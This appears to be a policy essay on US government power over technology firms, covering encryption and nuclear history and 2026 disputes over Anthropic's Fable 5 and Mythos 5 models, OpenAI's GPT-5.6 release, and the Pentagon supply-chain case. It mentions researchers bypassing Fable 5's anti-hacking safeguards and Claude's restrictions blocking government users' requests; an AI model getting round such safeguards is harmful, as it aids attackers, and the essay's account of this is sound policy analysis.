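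In 1999, a federal appeals court panel ruled that US export rules violated the free speech rights of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. By 1999, more than half of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the rules, and researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the US. In January 2000, the government let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single review.

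These events fit Leung's prediction of growing conflict, but not her expectation that the law would constrain companies more as the technology matured. The government's restrictions probably delayed the spread of strong encryption by several years, but they could not prevent it, because foreign competitors could supply the same thing and American companies lost sales for no obvious gain in security.

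The government did better where it could regulate a few companies with physical networks. A 1994 law required phone companies to open their networks to lawful wiretaps, but it didn't require them to decode messages that customers had encrypted themselves.

The NSA also found other ways to read messages. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme costing about $250 million a year to influence or weaken commercial encryption products. Police have had more trouble getting past encryption. Leung cites a Justice Department official's claim that it kept the FBI out of about 7,500 devices in 2017 that the bureau had legal authority to search, though the FBI later admitted that it had greatly overcounted.

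### The nuclear monopoly

Leung considered nuclear technology as a fourth case. She rated its economic value and its importance to security as high, but left it out because its range of uses was narrow. Her study therefore omits the clearest American example of state control.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of nearly all the material that could fuel a bomb or a reactor, and of the plants that produced it in quantity. Private companies ran many of those plants as contractors. The Act also made information about nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel secret by default. An idea could be secret from the moment a scientist had it, even if the scientist had never worked for the government. Someone who passed such information to another country to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

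The US government's nuclear monopoly was easier to create than a monopoly over AI would be. The government had already spent about $2 billion building the bomb, and no company had a large nuclear business to lose. The fiercest dispute in 1946 was over whether soldiers or civilians would be in charge, and scientists who lobbied for civilian control won. When companies became more interested in nuclear power, Congress loosened the monopoly, allowing them to own reactors under government licence from 1954 and the fuel from 1964.

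Secrecy protected the US government's nuclear monopoly less well than control of materials did. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, helped by spies. Britain followed in 1952, although the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had cut it off from American nuclear secrets despite the two countries' wartime partnership. In 1979, the US government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Anyone using the article to build a bomb would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium.

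### What makes a technology easier to control

The four technologies differ in ways that help explain why the government controlled some of them more easily than others.

| | Nuclear energy | Satellites | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Rockets and satellite parts | Pathogen samples, until laboratories can make their own | None once the method is public |
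| Secrecy | Strict from the start | Partial, mostly for military programmes | Little, as most research was open | Lost from the mid-1970s |
| Commercial demand | Small in 1946 | Large, but the government was a leading customer | Large and mostly civilian | Very large once people shopped online |
| Producers | The government and its contractors | A few large companies at first | More than 1,200 US companies by 1997 | Anyone who could program |
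| Result | State monopoly, later licensing | The state won, at a cost to US companies | Strong control of samples, weak control of publications | The state gave up most export limits |

Whether a technology has a physical bottleneck seems to matter most to a government's ability to control it. In biotechnology, the same government controlled samples much better than papers. With encryption, it could make phone companies open their networks to wiretaps but couldn't recall a free program. Strong commercial demand makes control harder but doesn't always prevent it, as the satellite case shows. Having many producers weakens control more, especially when some are abroad, because a domestic ban then sends customers to foreign competitors.

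AI resembles nuclear energy in some ways and cryptography in others. Training the most capable models takes large amounts of compute, and only a few companies do it. But a finished model is a file, and once a developer releases an open-weight model, a government can recall it no more easily than prosecutors could recall PGP. Kapoor and Narayanan also stress that the methods for training models are widely known. History therefore suggests that governments have their best chance of controlling AI before a model's release, and that this chance shrinks if training becomes cheap.

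Four cases can't show how much each feature matters, because the features tend to occur together. Nuclear energy had a bottleneck, strict secrecy, little commercial demand and a single owner, so its history doesn't show which of these the monopoly depended on.

Leung studied only technologies that had matured, so her sample can't include one that a government stopped early. She also required each country to be a leading technological power and then studied only the United States, so her sample provides little evidence about smaller countries, whose governments might have had no satellite makers to fine.

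More importantly, none of these technologies could replace the people a government depends on, so the historical cases are decent evidence about the start of the transition but much weaker evidence about what comes after.

### Leung's predictions for AI

Leung made her predictions in 2019, so events since then test her model more fairly than the cases that helped shape it. Her prediction about export controls has proved the most accurate. The US government has restricted sales of advanced chips, and in June 2026 it used export controls to take an AI model off the market. The prediction was fairly safe, because the Commerce Department had listed AI in 2018 among technologies it might control. The government has also sometimes backed away from controls, as when it declined to enforce the Biden administration's rule on model weights.

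She was also right that companies would face more pressure to serve national defence. She expected the industry to split between companies that refused military work on ethical grounds and others that accepted it with little protest. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic only partly fits this prediction, because Anthropic was willing to work with the military but objected to particular uses.

Her prediction of tighter legal limits is partly right. The government has found ways to restrict individual companies, but under the executive order of June 2, 2026, developers can still refuse to give it early access to their models.

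Leung's prediction that researchers would lose influence is the hardest to judge. In 2018, employee protests led Google not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. In 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, which supports her prediction. But when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. It is also unclear whose influence should count, because the model defines researchers as people at universities and non-profit institutions, while many leading AI researchers work for companies and some run them.

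### Whether state control did more harm than good

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that state control of communications technology has usually led to stagnation, favouritism and censorship. He says American regulators protected regional and national monopolies by controlling prices, licences and market entry, which denied consumers new options.

Thierer takes his explanation partly from the economist Alfred Kahn, who argued that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance needs the existing companies to stay healthy, and gradually comes to see their interests as the public's. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares. He concluded that it was too captured to reform, and then helped dismantle it.

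Thierer expects the same from government stakes in AI companies, and warns that officials could also influence what AI models tell people. He points out that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war.

This argument is compatible with governments remaining decisive, and most of Thierer's examples assume that governments can change what companies do. The exception is regulatory capture, in which a regulator mainly protects the companies it oversees, so an outcome that looks like the government's choice may be the companies' choice.

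The history of space technology offers evidence on both sides. In 1962, Congress created COMSAT, a company under mixed public and private control with an effective monopoly on American international satellite communications. COMSAT helped establish a worldwide network that more than 60 countries had joined by 1970. The Space Shuttle's legal monopoly on civilian launches, however, pushed private rocket makers out of the market, so the country had few alternatives when the Challenger disaster grounded the fleet in 1986. President Reagan ended the monopoly that December.

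Cryptography supports Thierer more clearly. Long after the government relaxed its export rules, many websites still accepted the weak keys those rules had required. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick some browsers into using these keys, which exposed Americans as well as foreigners.

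## How the US government controlled the release of AI models in 2026

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two AI models three days after their launch. Two weeks later, OpenAI released its next model only to a small group of customers, at officials' request. Both cases involved finished products from American companies, so they are better evidence of Washington's power at home than its export controls on chips are. In an executive order that same month, President Trump disclaimed any plan for compulsory licensing.

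### The executive order of June 2

The administration began to change course in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with alarming hacking abilities. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

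The review therefore comes before the first release to outsiders, which may happen well before the public launch. The order puts no conditions on training a model or using it inside the company.

The industry partly succeeded in weakening the plan. Trump postponed an earlier version in May, and the final one cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if the NSA defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

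According to a commentary in Just Security, an online law journal, Trump would have needed a new or existing statute that allowed him to make the review compulsory, and courts would have quickly stopped him without one. The order cites no such statute, but its general provisions preserve the powers federal agencies already have by law. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

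### The directive of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners working on cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter immediately required the company to have a licence before it let any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it would comply by switching off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

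The order applied to foreigners, but it stopped all use because it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking users' locations would not have been enough, because it counted anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident as foreign. An engineer in California on a temporary visa would have needed a licence.

Many people also use AI models without logging in to them directly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes companies that had built the models into coding tools, sales platforms and automated agents. Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of everyone using the models through these products. It had no time to split its customers into two groups, as software companies did under the encryption rules of the 1990s.

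### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use one to impose a licence requirement on a single company. The requirement applies immediately, and the bureau doesn't have to publish a draft rule and wait for comments, according to an article in the national security law publication Lawfare. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop companies from selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to another Just Security article. Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model.

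The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the government require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about those services. But it knows of no precedent for using the second power to restrict every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

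A more basic question is whether Anthropic exports anything when its model answers a question. The user sends text and gets text back, but never sees the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export unless they also transferred the technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the bureau lacked it.

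The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the part of the order that covered foreigners inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country legally counts as an export to that person's home country. But the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone doesn't count as a release.

The government's best reply may be that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay argues in response that the rule on foreigners inside the country exempts finished software, even though people can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from it.

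On June 23, Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left little time for a judge to test its theory that access is an export. The directive worked anyway, because Anthropic obeyed it within hours, far faster than any court was likely to rule. A later ruling against that theory would still make it harder for the government to issue another such directive.

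### The reasons and the terms of return

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's security concern. Reuters obtained a copy and reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking.

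Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. A member of Congress asked about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had assessed the risks itself and that this was the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said that no other department had needed to review the letter.

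Financial News' *Did the U.S. government's export restrictions on Anthropic's model* (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* report of a different concern. Officials had considered export controls after finding that Anthropic had given more organisations early access to Mythos than the government had approved. This raised questions about whether a South Korean telecommunications company's involvement had influenced the decision.

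Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It argued that no frontier developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports Anthropic's later tests of the Amazon findings. The researchers had got Fable 5 to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

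Anthropic had an interest in getting this result. But it reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with Kessler's suggestion that the government had independently found the models too risky. If Anthropic's tests were sound, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers from using this weakness, since they could get the same help elsewhere.

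On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to general use on July 1.

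In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic made four promises to the government:

- It would give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests.
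- It would quickly tell the government about serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It would set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide compute for government testing and research.
- It would work with officials and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's second letter also recorded a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. The government therefore gained more cooperation than the executive order called for, and the promises remained in place after the controls ended.

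The government got less of what it had ostensibly wanted, because foreigners could use Fable 5 again once the controls ended. It was unclear what Anthropic had done to address the Commerce Department's concerns about foreign access, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. The main technical change Anthropic described was the new filter, which also applies to Americans. The rule about foreigners seems to have mattered mostly as a quick way to get the product off the market.

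### How hard the directive tested the government's power

In Leicht's account, the companies never refused what officials asked. But Bove relays a *Politico* report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily before the directive. If that is right, the company refused a request and the government then got its way by issuing an order. That would meet the test of decisiveness for one outcome, the deployment of a particular product.

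But Anthropic had strong reasons to comply quickly. Bove points out that it relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to go public, after investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. An open fight with the administration could have spoiled the share sale, as could the risk that officials might switch off its models at will. A company that no longer needed customers or outside investors would have less to lose from such a fight.

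The directive also had little effect on Anthropic's internal work. It kept the company's foreign employees from using the models, at least until the second letter restored their access to Mythos 5. This could seriously hurt a company whose research depends on foreign staff. But American employees could still use both models, and nothing in the published accounts of the letter suggests that Anthropic had to stop training new ones.

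This gap matters for transformative AI because a company that kept its best AI to itself, as in one of Cotra's scenarios, might have no customers for the government to cut off. An order to stop selling the model would then have almost no effect, though export controls could still limit what the company's foreign researchers see.

The controls also lasted only 18 days. The public record doesn't show whether the government ended them because it had obtained a repair and several useful promises, or because keeping a leading American product off the market was costly. The first explanation would suggest that the government could keep such controls in place for longer if it had to.

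### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

On the same day that Mythos 5 returned to approved users, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It had shown them to the government beforehand. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical analysis company Stratfor, describes the partners as vetted by the government. CNBC reported in July that officials were choosing who got access.

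OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned to release the models to everyone that day. On July 8, twelve days after the limited release, *Axios* reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The action against Anthropic had left open whether officials had singled it out, because it had been fighting the Pentagon for months. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the question was settled when OpenAI, which had no such dispute, had to wait as well.

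OpenAI described its decision as a response to a request, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that didn't do as officials wished. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A government that has carried out a threat once may not need to repeat it, so later cooperation can be evidence of its power even if it looks voluntary. The evidence is weaker than in Anthropic's case, however, because waiting twelve days was a small concession, which OpenAI called a short-term step and the best path to wider release.

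Writers on both the right and the left described the result as licensing in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, says its author predicted this when Trump signed the executive order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that the president now controls the standards that models must meet, who gets them early and when the public gets them, all without clear authority from Congress.

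The description is right about who made the final decision, but an ordinary licensing system also has published standards, and a company that fails to meet them can usually appeal. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, called the new system "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to the business news site PYMNTS. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not prepared for them.

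The lack of rules makes the power easier to use and to abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The think tank doesn't claim that either has happened, but it complains that outsiders might never find out if one did.

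### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary review. On August 3, a White House official said they had met the deadline but would not say what was in the framework or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with staff from some technology companies, but companies that had not been invited still did not know what it said. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people who said the administration did not intend to publish the framework. The executive order doesn't require publication.

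Three people familiar with the White House's vetting policy told reporters that it would concentrate on the best American models and exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). At the time, the exempt models were less capable than the top American ones. But review before release matters most for open-weight models, because a government can't recall them afterwards. The exemption makes more sense as a way to avoid slowing American developers in their competition with China. It also makes the review depend on the most dangerous models staying with a few companies that keep their weights private.

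Secrecy may also help the largest companies, because a small company can't prepare for a review whose rules only its competitors have read. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) points out that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. By September, a coalition of groups on the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework.

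The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether a company that refuses a review faces any consequences, or whether officials are following their own procedure.

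By then, the administration had started a second voluntary arrangement, the September 29 pledge formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed it. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and stronger internal controls. The plan covers more of the companies' internal work than the June order does, because controls and audits can cover a model before anyone outside has used it, but the companies do the work themselves. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the pledge in many respects as a path towards self-regulation.

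A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On December 3, its chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines for the pledge's four main goals (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

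These deadlines make the pledge easier to check. Because the accord is still nonbinding, a missed deadline would be more informative than a met one. If officials responded with another export-control letter, that would show the pledge was voluntary largely in name, as the release of GPT-5.6 was. If they did nothing, the companies would be regulating themselves, despite the White House ceremony.

### The proposals in Congress

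Members of both parties were uneasy about how the administration had used its power. At the July hearing, the Democrat Gregory Meeks complained that officials increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. The Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler said he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

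Anthropic wants a law too. It said on the day of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process authorised by Congress and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress also accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants any such order to be disclosed publicly and reviewed by the courts, and Congress to be able to overrule it.

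By early December, legislators had put forward three major proposals, which the AI policy publication Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of them is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the government this blocking power, providing a firmer legal basis for something like the June directive. It would not set binding federal safety standards for companies to meet in advance.

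Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before they release an advanced model. Anthropic did not need permission to launch Fable 5 in June, so officials had to find a legal way to stop it after the launch. Under Schiff's bill, the model would have stayed off the market until the government approved it, so delay would favour the regulator.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would involve the government most deeply in the companies' work. It would place government evaluators inside them and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, which neither the June order nor the export-control letter attempted. That could give officials some power over a company improving its AI in private with no plans to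 sell it. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have begun until mid-2028.

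## What US law lets the government compel or take over

The government lifted its June 2026 export controls on Anthropic before a court could review them. Two courts did rule on the Pentagon's earlier dispute with the company, and they reached opposite results. That dispute is the best evidence so far of what US law lets officials do to an AI company that refuses their demands.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

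Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. At the time, the company's terms already barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

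In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for a new contract term that would let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous weapons reliably, and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI changed what the government could learn about people. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

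On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

Amodei refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3.

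The government's central argument is reasonable. AFPI, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a company embedded in military systems should not be able to veto lawful operations. Voters can't remove such a company as they could a president who fights a war badly.

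### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth based the designation on two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had to challenge the designation separately under each law, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit appeals court sole authority over cases under the newer one.

| | Section 3252 (2011) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
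| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, September 25, 2026 |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stays in force |

In the San Francisco case, Lin held that Section 3252 is about covert attacks, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by arguing openly over contract terms. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic showed that it can't reach, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. Government lawyers then argued that the company might sabotage a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people can't inspect.

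Lin also held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had announced the designation on social media before his staff wrote the justification. Emil Michael, who wrote the four-page justification, was also the Pentagon's negotiator. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

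The government also conceded what many analysts had already argued, that no statute let Hegseth stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law much more broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains his reasoning. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant something. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so under this reading a company can be a supply-chain risk because it openly limits what its product will do.

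Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not reassure the majority. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as answering that the Pentagon can't rely on AI "trapped in amber". The military would need new versions, and Anthropic would decide how to train them. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the one such incident Lin discusses, a health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

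Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, she concluded that Congress meant subversion by deception. According to CCIA, she warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Anthropic's replacement could therefore face the same threat.

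The two results are compatible because the definitions differ, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with how Lin read the narrower one. But the courts disagree about why Hegseth acted. Lin thought he was retaliating against a critic, while Katsas thought he was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Lin's account is better supported. The president and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology when they announced its punishment, and the government later said it would have worried about tampering no matter what contract Anthropic signed. In Katsas's favor, Anthropic refused the term before Hegseth acted, and the Pentagon had tolerated the company's views on AI safety for years.

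On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though congressional records point to a narrower purpose. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

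### What the designation cost

Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers tied to the Pentagon. It estimated the total loss for 2026 at several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the dispute. One partner, whose contract was worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

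Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has already cost it billions in lost business. The figures in Lin's order are mostly forecasts of what would happen if she did not suspend the measures before her. She suspended them on March 26, and while they were suspended, the company's valuation rose.

Federal agencies stopped using Anthropic's models only briefly. The Treasury, the State Department and several others began dropping them within days of Trump's order. After Lin suspended the order, the administration let officials and contractors go back to using Claude, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. In April, news outlets reported that the NSA and NASA were starting to use Mythos. Lin treated this as evidence that the government had never really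 believed Anthropic was a saboteur.

The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April. The judges described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and were unwilling to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

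The Pentagon was only partly decisive. It was free to choose its suppliers, as even Lin agreed, and it could penalize Anthropic for refusing its terms. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. But in seven months of punishment and litigation, Hegseth did not get the unrestricted use of Claude he had demanded.

### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have gone further, but he didn't use it. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to renew most of it periodically. It lets the president make a company accept a government contract and perform it before its other work. Wilfully disobeying is a crime, though the maximum penalty is only a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. In 2020, Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators.

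The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and collect information from industry. In 2023, the Biden administration used the Act in an executive order that required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to give way depends on what the government ordered. Lin found that the two restrictions on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see what the military did with Claude. So an order could have demanded the same model under a different contract. But the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the product. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government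 could have replied that a private policy can't override a defence statute.

An order to retrain Claude so that it would do things it currently refuses would have been harder to defend. Anthropic could have argued that no such product existed and that the order violated its right to free speech. In 2024, the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as protected expression, and a developer might claim the same protection for its choices about how a model responds. That argument would be stronger for what a model says about politics than for whether it will operate a drone.

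Compelled AI work is also harder to inspect than an order of ventilators, which officials can count. They might not notice if unwilling engineers trained a model less well than they could have.

Used more aggressively, the Act might let the government centralise AI development without owning anything. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the president would compel companies to accept contracts for a government-led AGI project, then use the allocation power to direct scarce computing resources to it. The effect would be close to nationalisation, because other developers would keep their shareholders and existing models but couldn't get enough compute to train frontier models.

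Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but notes that whether it is feasible is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The president can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the military can't otherwise get enough without serious disruption. Advanced chips could plausibly qualify. A bigger obstacle is that since 2022 the Supreme Court has explicitly required clear permission from Congress before agencies make decisions of vast economic importance. Congress wrote the Act to speed up military production, and judges may doubt that it also meant to let a president bar everyone else from working at an industry's frontier.

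### The steel seizure and the price of a taking

The leading case on takeovers also comes from the Korean War. In April 1952, President Truman expected a strike to stop steel production and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Truman said the troops needed the steel. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The Court held that no statute authorised the seizure, and that the president's role as commander in chief did not let him take private property to keep factories running at home.

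Courts still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson thought the president's power is greatest when he acts with permission from Congress, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it, so Truman's order fell into the weakest category.

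A president who sent officials to take over an AI company on his own authority would face the same problem. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A president would have a much better argument if he used the Act's surviving powers over contracts and allocation, because he could claim that Congress had authorized him to act. Officials will therefore probably stretch an existing statute before trying an open seizure, as they did with export controls in June.

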